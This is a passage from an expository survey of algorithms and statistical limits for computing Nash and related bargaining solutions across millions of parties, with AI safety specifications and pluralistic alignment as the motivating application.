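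The running times of early algorithms for this problem grew steeply with the number of parties, n. *PDHCG* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 method whose time bound grows as n⁸ and a later one that reduced this to n⁴. For a million parties, n⁴ is 10²⁴. The later method is an interior-point method. Solvers of this type solve a large system of linear equations at every step and can run out of memory.

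First-order methods avoid those equations by taking many cheap steps. The version that Liu and colleagues describe repeats two of them:

1. Raise the price of each good that the parties are together trying to buy too much of, and lower the price of each good with some left over.
2. Let each party adjust its purchases to the new prices, without moving too far from what it held before.

Suppose party 1 values goods A and B equally, party 2 wants only A, and each has a budget of 1. At a price of 0.5 for each good, party 2 would like two units of A, but only one exists, so the price of A rises. Once both prices reach 1, party 2 buys A, party 1 buys B, and nothing is left over.

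The second step suits large populations because each party's update uses only its own values and the list of prices. A graphics processor (GPU) can therefore update huge numbers of parties at once. Liu and colleagues also average the results of many steps and restart from the average, and they prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each restart. They solved problems with tens of millions of variables, and their tests included transaction data from the Chinese retailer JD.com.

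Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) solved larger markets in *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity*, using a variant of the program in which buyers can keep some of their money. Their largest market had 10 million buyers and 4,000 goods. Each buyer valued about 40 of the goods, which gave 440 million variables. The table compares their solver with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, at the looser of two accuracy settings.

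| Buyers | One GPU | Eight GPUs | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 s | 0.49 s | 0.60 s |
| 100,000 | 4.4 s | 1.1 s | 68 s |
| 1,000,000 | 47 s | 5.9 s | 688 s |
| 10,000,000 | 232 s | 34 s | Failed |

No other solver in the comparison finished the largest problem within one hour and the available memory. Requiring a hundred times the precision added only about ten seconds on one GPU. But the researchers tested one market of each size, with buyers' values drawn at random, and real preferences could be harder to handle.

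First-order methods are sometimes slower than interior-point methods. In the tests reported in *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* (2025), a first-order solver took about 1,300 seconds on markets with 200,000 buyers and 1,000 goods, while the interior-point solver MOSEK took about 280. But only the first-order solver solved all 50 test problems, because the interior-point solvers failed more often as the markets grew.

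A result can also be accurate overall but far off for one person. If a solver handling a million people stops when the average log gain is within a millionth of its maximum, one person could still have only 37% of the gain they should have, because the natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −1 and that loss lowers the average by only about a millionth. An arbitrator would have to check individual results as well as the overall score.

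A safety specification differs from these markets because everyone lives under the same rules, so no party can adjust its own share. A single Nash program is still enough if the specification consists of adjustable numbers and each party's gain is concave in them, meaning that averaging two settings gives the party at least the average of its gains from each. Without concavity, a solver might stop at a false peak far from the Nash solution, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this.

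### Choices that cannot be divided

Suppose two heirs divide five items that both value at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Giving each item in turn to whoever has less so far produces totals of 17 and 13, with a product of 221. The best division, 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, has a product of 225. An arbitrator can check every division of five items between two heirs, but there are 10⁵⁰ ways to divide 50 items among ten heirs.

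Maximizing the Nash product when dividing indivisible goods is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. Researchers therefore look for approximations. An algorithm has an approximation factor of α if the geometric mean of the parties' utilities in its solution is always at least 1/α of the best possible.

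From 2018 until July 2026, the best approximation factor was e^(1/e), about 1.445, which guarantees 69.2% of the best geometric mean. *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, 2026) then improved the factor to e^(1/e) − c for some positive constant c. The improvement is so small that *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) still gives the best guarantee as about 69.2%. This guarantee applies when the parties have equal weights, each good goes to one party, and a party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it.

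The algorithm starts from a relaxed problem in which parties can hold fractions of bundles, then rounds the result at random to whole goods. Earlier work showed that rounding lowers each party's expected log utility by at most 1/e, which gives the factor e^(1/e). A party loses that much only if it holds fractions of a few very valuable goods that add up to about 63% of one good, and everything else it holds is worth little by comparison. If almost all parties are in this position, Viswanathan's algorithm allocates the valuable goods first and directs the less valuable ones to parties that missed out.

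There is also a limit to how good an approximation can be. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) proves that achieving any factor below about 1.0761 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. The conjecture is that a certain labelling problem on networks is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI has since proved it, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that specialists including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, have studied the proof closely. The best achievable guarantee therefore lies between about 69% and 93%, unless P = NP.

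Aggarwal and colleagues study a simple kind of preference, in which each party values each good more than all its lower-ranked goods combined. The problem remains NP-hard even if all parties rank the goods in the same order. When they share a ranking and the number of parties is fixed, an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the hardness in this case comes from letting the number of parties grow.

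Other assumptions lead to weaker results. For additive values with unequal weights, such as population weights for representatives, the best factor from earlier work listed in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) is still essentially e^(1/e). For a broader class of values, in which a bundle is worth no more than the sum of its parts, an earlier guarantee for unequal weights worsened in proportion to n, so it is useless for a million parties. If goods are worth more together than apart, *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) shows that even approximation is NP-hard.

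A guarantee for the geometric mean also gives individuals little protection. Among a million people, an allocation could reach 69.2% of the best geometric mean and still give about 26,600 of them a millionth of what they would get in the best allocation. The percentage test limits how badly anyone can fare under the Nash solution, but it applies only to the exact solution.

Lotteries make the computation much easier. If values are additive, a 30% chance of a painting is worth as much to someone as 30% of a divisible one. The Eisenberg–Gale program then finds the Nash solution, with each share treated as a probability. The same approach can work for a shared document. A specification with 100 yes-or-no clauses has about 10³⁰ versions, but if each person's gain is the sum of their gains from the individual clauses, the Nash program has only 100 variables, one probability per clause. This shortcut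 fails if the clauses interact, as safety rules often would, and it leaves the final text to chance.

### Bargaining without utility functions

All these calculations require numerical utilities, which few people could supply. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) describes a method in which a mediator needs to know only each party's favourite outcome and, for each proposal, the direction in which the party would most like to move it. The mediator can estimate both by asking the party which of two outcomes it prefers.

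The mediator then moves the proposal in a weighted combination of these directions, giving more weight to parties whose favourites are further away, and repeats. The work per step grows only in proportion to the number of parties and the number of quantities to settle.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method that uses only this information can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 gains 1 − x² and party 2 gains 1 − (1 − x)², so both solutions are x = 1/2. If party 1 gains 1 − x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. But party 1 still wants to move towards 0 and party 2 towards 1, so the mediator hears the same answers in both cases.

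The procedure of Gupta and colleagues gives 1/2 both times, because its result depends on how each party ranks the outcomes, not on the numbers assigned to them. A party therefore cannot gain by understating its risk aversion, whereas under the Nash solution it can. The procedure also treats the parties symmetrically. If each party's dissatisfaction rises smoothly and at an increasing rate with distance from its favourite outcome, the process converges to a Pareto optimal outcome, but Gupta and colleagues give no limit on the number of steps.

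When there is only one number to settle, the procedure ends at the average of the parties' favourites. In the example of one party against n − 1 others, this average is x = 1/n, which is also the Nash solution. But someone with a mild preference counts as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake, and parties can shift the average by misreporting their favourites. With several numbers to settle, the outcome can also depend on the units used for each, because the mediator must measure distances between proposals. The procedure does not use the disagreement point, so it does not ensure that everyone does at least as well as with no deal.

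The experiments were small. In one, 10 simulated agents arranged themselves on a plane, and in another, 2, 3, 5 or 10 simulated investors chose a shared portfolio of up to 50 stocks. The mediator asked each investor between 1 and 10,000 comparison questions per step, for up to 1,000 steps. Asking more questions brought the result closer to the one from exact directions, and the mediator had to ask more questions when the portfolio had more stocks.

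At the highest setting, an investor could face 10 million questions, which is more than any person could answer. Adding parties does not increase the number each must answer. Software might be able to answer on people's behalf if it had accurate enough information about their preferences.

### A simulation with 20 stakeholders

*Bargaining Over Bias* tests a proposed protocol, "median-then-Nash", that would be much easier to run with a large population. The stakeholders' median positions first narrow the range of the negotiation, and Nash bargaining then settles the terms. In the test, 20 simulated stakeholders negotiate three settings of an AI system: how large a disparity between groups to allow, how heavily to weigh harms, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

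Over 150 rounds, this protocol produced a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. It reached agreement every time, while a rule that required unanimity never did. The totals measure how satisfied the stakeholders were with the negotiated settings, not how the AI system then affected people.

The simulation measures the advantage over Nash bargaining by the sum of satisfaction, which the Nash solution does not maximize. An exact Nash calculation over the full range would do at least as well on the Nash product, because narrowing the range cannot raise the highest product available.

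A computer could find the medians of three settings for a million people almost instantly, and anyone with the reports could check the results. But the median can completely fail to reflect what a large minority wants. If 51% of people want a setting of 0 and 49% want 1, the median is 0, and a Nash step confined to settings near 0 could do little for the 49%.

A million parties is 50,000 times as many as the 20 in the simulation, and some problems appear only at that scale. A group of 20 is unlikely to include anyone who gains nothing from any proposal, but a population of a million may well include such a person. Unanimous agreement also becomes practically impossible. If each party independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 99%, all 20 accept it 82% of the time, but the probability that all million accept it is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰.

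## Estimating the outcome from samples and noisy answers

The calculations so far use exact gains for every party. With a million parties, an arbitrator would more likely question only a sample of them, which introduces sampling error, and get imprecise answers, which adds measurement error. How much each error affects the estimated outcome depends on the bargaining solution.

### Asking only some of the parties

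The Nash solution maximizes the average log gain, and a random sample estimates this average well as long as no gain is too close to zero. Suppose every gain lies between 0.01 and 1, so that log gains lie between −4.6 and 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of about 15,600 parties then gives an average log gain within 0.05 of the true one with 95% probability. The estimated geometric mean is then within about 5% of its true value, whether the population is a million or a billion. Comparing 100 fixed proposals at once with the same confidence takes about 35,000 parties. If gains can be as low as 0.0001, the range of log gains doubles and the sample must be four times as large.

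The smallest gain in a population is much harder to estimate, because the party that has it may not be in the sample. A random sample of 1,000 from a very large population has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or 37%, of missing everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. The arbitrator would have to question 95% of the population to have a 95% chance of including one particular person.

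Missing a small group in the sample barely affects the estimated average. If 0.1% of people gain 0.01 and the rest gain 1, leaving out the small group raises the geometric mean by only about 0.5%. But the omission can greatly change what the group gets. In the one-against-many example, 0.1% of the population gains x and everyone else gains 1 − x. For the whole population, the Nash solution is x = 0.001, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are both x = 0.5. The table shows what an arbitrator would choose by applying each rule to a sample of 1,000.

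| Group members in the sample | Probability | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.003 or more | 0.5 |

Under the Nash solution, the group gets nothing in 37% of samples, but its average share over many samples is exactly right, and the difference barely affects the majority. Under the other two rules, half of everyone's possible gain depends on whether the sample includes at least one member of the group.

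An arbitrator who knows the groups in advance can question a fixed number of people from each and weight the answers by group size. This ensures that the sample includes every listed group, but it can still miss a minority that nobody listed.

### Errors in the measured gains

Measurement error affects the Nash solution in a less obvious way. Suppose a party's true gain is g, and the arbitrator's estimate is g + e, where the error e is zero on average and has a standard error of s. For small errors,

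log(g + e) ≈ log g + e/g − e²/(2g²).

If a gain g is estimated with a small error e, the log of the estimate is about log g + e/g − e²/(2g²). The middle term averages out to zero when the errors do, but the last one does not, because e² is never negative. The estimated log gain is therefore too low on average, by about s²/(2g²), where s is the standard error. With a standard error of 0.05, the bias is about −0.00125 at a gain of 1 and −0.125 at a gain of 0.1.

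This bias can change which proposal wins, and questioning more parties does not remove it. Suppose proposal A gives half the population a gain of 1 and the other half 0.1, while proposal B gives everyone 0.31. The geometric means are 0.316 and 0.31, so the Nash rule selects A. If every measured gain is too high or too low by 0.05 with equal probability, the estimated geometric means in a large population are about 0.294 and 0.306, and the rule selects B. Noise makes the Nash rule penalize small gains more than it would with exact measurements.

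The approximation fails for very small gains. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.05, about 2.3% of people with a true gain of 0.1 will appear to gain nothing or to lose. That is about 23,000 in a million such people, and any one of them would make the estimated product useless.

Asking each person more questions helps more than asking more people. Suppose the arbitrator can ask a million questions, and log gains vary across people with a standard deviation of 1. Asking a million people one question each gives a sampling error of about 0.001, but leaves the bias of −0.125 for everyone with a gain of 0.1. Asking 10,000 people 100 questions each raises the sampling error to 0.01 and cuts that bias to about −0.00125. This assumes that the errors in a person's answers are independent, but someone who misjudges how a policy would affect them will probably misjudge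 it in the same direction every time.

The Nash solution is scale-invariant, so errors in the units of a party's utility do not affect it, but errors in the party's fallback do. If a party gains 0.1 over its fallback and the arbitrator overestimates that fallback by 0.05, the gain appears to be 0.05 and the party's marginal weight doubles.

The egalitarian solution has a different problem. The smallest of many noisy estimates usually has a large negative error. If a million parties all gain exactly 1 and the standard error is 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.76. The rule would then give priority to a party that is no worse off than anyone else. The estimated average log gain in the same population would be too low by only 0.00125.

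### Telling a small gain from none

The requirement that gains stay away from zero is essential. Cousins gives an example with two equally weighted groups. Everyone in group 1 has utility 1. Each person in group 2 has utility 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the group's average is p. The Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the two averages, is therefore √p.

If p is 0, every answer from group 2 is 0. But if p is 0.0004, a sample of a few hundred will probably also contain only zeros, although the Nash welfare is then 0.02. No method of estimation can tell these cases apart until the sample is large enough to contain a 1. Getting within ε of the true Nash welfare with a failure probability of at most δ takes about

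ln(1/δ)/(4ε²)

answers. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, that is about 7,500. Telling an average utility of 0 from one of 0.02 takes only about 150.

Unequal weights make the problem far worse. If group 2 has weight w, the Nash welfare is p^w, and the number of answers needed is about

ln(1/δ)/(2ε)^(1/w).

| Weight of group 2 | Answers needed for ε = 0.1 | Answers needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75 | 7,500 |
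| 1/4 | 1,900 | 19 million |
| 1/10 | 29 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of samples needed grows without limit as w approaches zero, so no sample size is enough for all weights. The difficulty comes entirely from the jump in the geometric mean at zero gain. In a population of a million, where each party has a weight of one in a million, a party whose gain is one ten-billionth of everyone else's lowers the geometric mean by only about 0.002%, while a party with no gain lowers it to zero. An arbitrator who knows that every gain is above some floor, or who adds a small constant to every gain, does not need to tell these cases apart. The remedies for the veto at zero gain therefore also make it possible to estimate the Nash objective.

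Cousins instead proposes measuring harm rather than benefit. The arbitrator would minimize a power mean of the groups' losses, with an exponent of 1 or more. The error in this mean is at most the largest error in any group's average loss. With losses between 0 and 1 and 1,000 observations per group, the error is, with 95% probability, at most 0.047 for two groups and 0.094 for a million. However, a million groups would require a billion observations in total, and the method gives up scale invariance because it compares one group's losses directly with another's.

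Estimates become less reliable when a rule gives small groups more weight. Cousins trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and gradually increased the weight on the racial groups it served worst. Results for those groups generally improved, but the gap between performance on the training data and on new data tended to widen, because the model increasingly depended on groups with only a few hundred members.

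*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) gives a more general result. It shows that maximizing a power mean of utilities usually takes only polynomially more data than minimizing a power mean of losses. The exceptions are exponents close to zero, as in the Nash case, and very small weights, where the difference is exponential. A Nash bargain among a million equally weighted people meets both conditions.

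### Learning by trying options

An arbitrator might also learn people's utilities by adopting a policy, seeing how everyone fares and adjusting it. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies this process over T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a lottery over K options, draws one option and sees what it gives each of the n parties. The learner's regret is how far, in total, the geometric mean of expected utilities falls short of what the best fixed lottery would have achieved.

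If each option's average utilities stay the same over time, their algorithm has a regret of at most about

K^(2/n) × T^((n−1)/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on T. The average shortfall per round therefore falls in proportion to T^(−1/n). To halve it, the learner needs 4 times as many rounds with two parties, 1,024 times as many with ten, and about a million times as many with twenty.

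Earlier algorithms that maximize the product of utilities directly have a regret proportional to √T for any number of parties. This guarantees little when there are many parties, even though the rate looks much better. If 20 parties each have a utility of 0.5, the product is about 0.000001, so an algorithm can come very close to the best product while serving everyone badly.

The worst case for the geometric mean again involves a party with utility close to zero. All parties but one get a utility of 1 from every option, and the last party gets a tiny benefit from one of the K options and nothing from the others. The benefit is so small that the learner cannot find the right option in T rounds. With 100 options, a million rounds and two parties, a learner that picks at random achieves a geometric mean of 0.001, when the best possible is 0.01. With a million parties, it achieves 0.999986, when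 the best possible is 0.999991. The shortfall almost disappears, although the last party still gets only a hundredth of what it could have had.

The guarantee therefore becomes useless as n grows, but this kind of example also does less harm to the overall score. Zhang and colleagues leave open how the lowest achievable regret depends on n.

If utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the learner may never improve. Two parties and two options are enough to show this. Party 2 always gets 1, and party 1 gets either 0 or 1 from each option. The table gives the probability of each combination in two possible worlds.

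| Party 1's utility from options 1 and 2 | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 0 and 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 and 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 30% | 20% |

In both worlds, option 1 gives party 1 a utility of 1 in 40% of rounds and option 2 does so in 50%. The learner sees the result of only one option per round, so it can never tell the worlds apart. But the best lottery gives option 1 a probability of 20% in world A and about 31% in world B, because the geometric mean in each round depends on how often both options succeed in the same round.

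The problem disappears if the learner also sees how each party would have fared under the options it did not choose. Zhang and colleagues then achieve a regret of order √(K·T·log T), which does not depend on the number of parties. If at least half the parties are indifferent among the options in every round, the regret grows only in proportion to K·log T. That condition is fairly plausible in a large population, where most people may not care about most decisions. An arbitrator therefore has good reason to ask people about the alternatives as well as the policy in force.

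### Estimated ideal points

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each party's largest possible gain. Estimates of this gain tend to be too high because the arbitrator takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which favours options with positive errors. If a party rates 100 options that are all worth the same to it, with a standard error of 0.05, its highest rating will exceed the true value by about 0.125 on average. With ten options, the excess is about 0.077.

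If every ideal point is overestimated by the same percentage, the outcome does not change, because the solution depends only on the ratios between them. But a party with small gains or unusually noisy answers will have its ideal point overestimated by a larger percentage. It then tends to get more than its proper share, as if it had exaggerated on purpose.

The fairness method of Han and colleagues looks at what fraction of its possible improvement each group gets, and maximizes the smallest of these fractions. It estimates a group's possible improvement from the model that best fits the group's own sample, but that model partly fits random noise. In ordinary linear regression with d coefficients and a sample of m people, the model's error on that sample is on average lower than the true minimum by a fraction d/m. With ten coefficients, that is 10% for a group of 100 people and 0.1% for a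 group of 10,000, so small groups appear to have more to gain than they do. Measuring the fitted model's error on new data makes the possible improvement look too small instead, because a model fitted to a sample does slightly worse than the best one.

Han and colleagues prove that these errors shrink as the samples grow. Let Δ be the smallest improvement over the baseline that is possible for any group, and let m be the size of the smallest group's sample. With high probability, the smallest fraction that any group actually gets falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to 1/Δ and, under standard conditions, to 1/√m. This bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

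The dependence on Δ is more serious when there are many parties, because it is more likely that one of them has almost nothing to gain. If one group has a tenth as much to gain, keeping the same guarantee takes 100 times as much data. The method's guarantee that no group will do worse than the baseline also holds only up to the estimation error.

The experiments use income data for full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. Han and colleagues divided workers in each of the 50 states by sex or by race and predicted their incomes from one of four characteristics, which gave 400 cases. In 26% of them, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. In Hawaii, with income predicted from age, minimizing the larger of the two groups' absolute shortfalls gave white workers 78% of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24%. In North Dakota, with income predicted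 from education, the same method gave women 58% and left men worse off than the baseline. Maximizing the smaller of the two fractions made them equal in both states.

These results show that the choice of units often matters in real data. But they involve only two groups at a time, so they do not test the lexicographic version that Han and colleagues propose for more than two groups, or how the method performs when there are many groups with very small samples.

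### Learning many parties' preferences together

A language model's developers usually have only comparisons between answers, and often too few from any one group to learn its preferences well. Combining the groups' comparisons gives more data but can hide disagreement between them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the population values three answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the combined data, every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. A model trained on these data might choose A or C, which half the population values at 0. If the developers keep the groups' data separate, the Nash rule chooses B and both groups get 1/2. A coin toss between A and C would also give each group an expected reward of 1/2, but Zhong and colleagues consider only models that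 give a single answer to each prompt.

Like the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, theirs uses everyone's data to learn what the parties' preferences have in common. It describes each answer by d features and assumes that r combinations of these features, with r much smaller than d, account for everything the parties care about. With n parties and m comparisons from each, the error in any party's estimated rewards is at most of order

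√([r² + (d·r²·log d)/n + log(n/δ)]/m),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The middle term is the cost of finding the shared combinations, which the parties divide among themselves. With 1,000 features and five combinations, the terms in square brackets add up as follows for δ = 5%.

| Parties | Shared combinations | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,269 | 30 | 17,300 |
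| 1,000 | 173 | 35 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 42 | 42 |

By this formula, each party in a population of a million needs about 1/400 as many comparisons as each party in a group of ten. Unusually for results in this field, having more parties makes estimation easier. But the theorem also requires m to be much larger than d, so each party would still need to make well over 1,000 comparisons. That is feasible for a party with many members to ask, such as a country or a profession, but not for most individuals.

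Zhong and colleagues calculate each candidate policy's Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, and choose the policy with the highest result. Its shortfall from the best policy has a bound of the same form, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the data contain little information about the best policy's answers. Under the Nash rule, using the least favourable rewards can give parties with little data more influence than parties whose preferences are well known. If a party's gain is estimated at 0.3, give or take 0.2, the calculation uses 0.1, which triples the party's marginal weight.

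As in maximin training, comparisons do not determine the zero point of the rewards. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a constant to every reward to make them all positive, and they note that the choice of constant can change the best policy. Suppose one answer gives two parties rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.4 each. With a constant of 0.1, the products are 0.11 and 0.25, so the Nash rule picks the second answer. With a constant of 1, the products are 2 and 1.96, so it picks the first. Because more data cannot determine the constant, someone has to choose it on other grounds.

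### Learning the welfare function from past decisions

All these methods assume the arbitrator has already chosen a rule. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether we can infer from past decisions which rule a policymaker was following. They assume the rule was a power mean, possibly with unequal weights, and try to recover the exponent q and the weights.

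Suppose an official can give two people utilities of either (4, 1) or (2, 2). The geometric means are equal, so if the official gives both people the same weight, choosing (4, 1) implies a q of zero or more, and choosing (2, 2) implies a q of zero or less. Further decisions narrow the range. With more people, the preferred option can change several times as q rises, so more decisions are necessary.

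If the weights are known, the number of decisions needed to predict the official's other choices accurately grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of people affected. If the weights are unknown, it grows in proportion to n·log n, because there are n weights to learn. For a million people, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and n·log n is about 20 million. Mistaken decisions raise the number needed in both cases. If the official picks the wrong option 10% of the time, the bound rises by about 56%, and if the error rate is 40%, the bound is 25 times as large as it would be without errors.

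Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with utilities that an earlier study had estimated for 18 people involved in a food donation service. They simulated a decision-maker with a known exponent q and random weights, and the method's estimates came closer to the true values with more data and less noise. The estimates of q varied more when its true value was negative, possibly because the exact value then makes less difference to the decisions. Since the decisions were simulated, the test does not show that real officials follow any power mean.

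The method also assumes that everyone's utilities are known, and Pardeshi and colleagues leave the case of estimated utilities to future work. Measurement error could easily lead to wrong conclusions. In the earlier example with proposals A and B, an official who maximizes the true Nash product chooses A. An observer whose noisy measurements give B the higher product would wrongly conclude that the official gives less weight to small gains than the Nash rule does.

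Scale is another obstacle. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that running their algorithm for a country of 100 million people could take too many resources to be practical. Grouping people would reduce the number of weights, but someone would then have to choose the groups and decide how to combine the utilities within each one.
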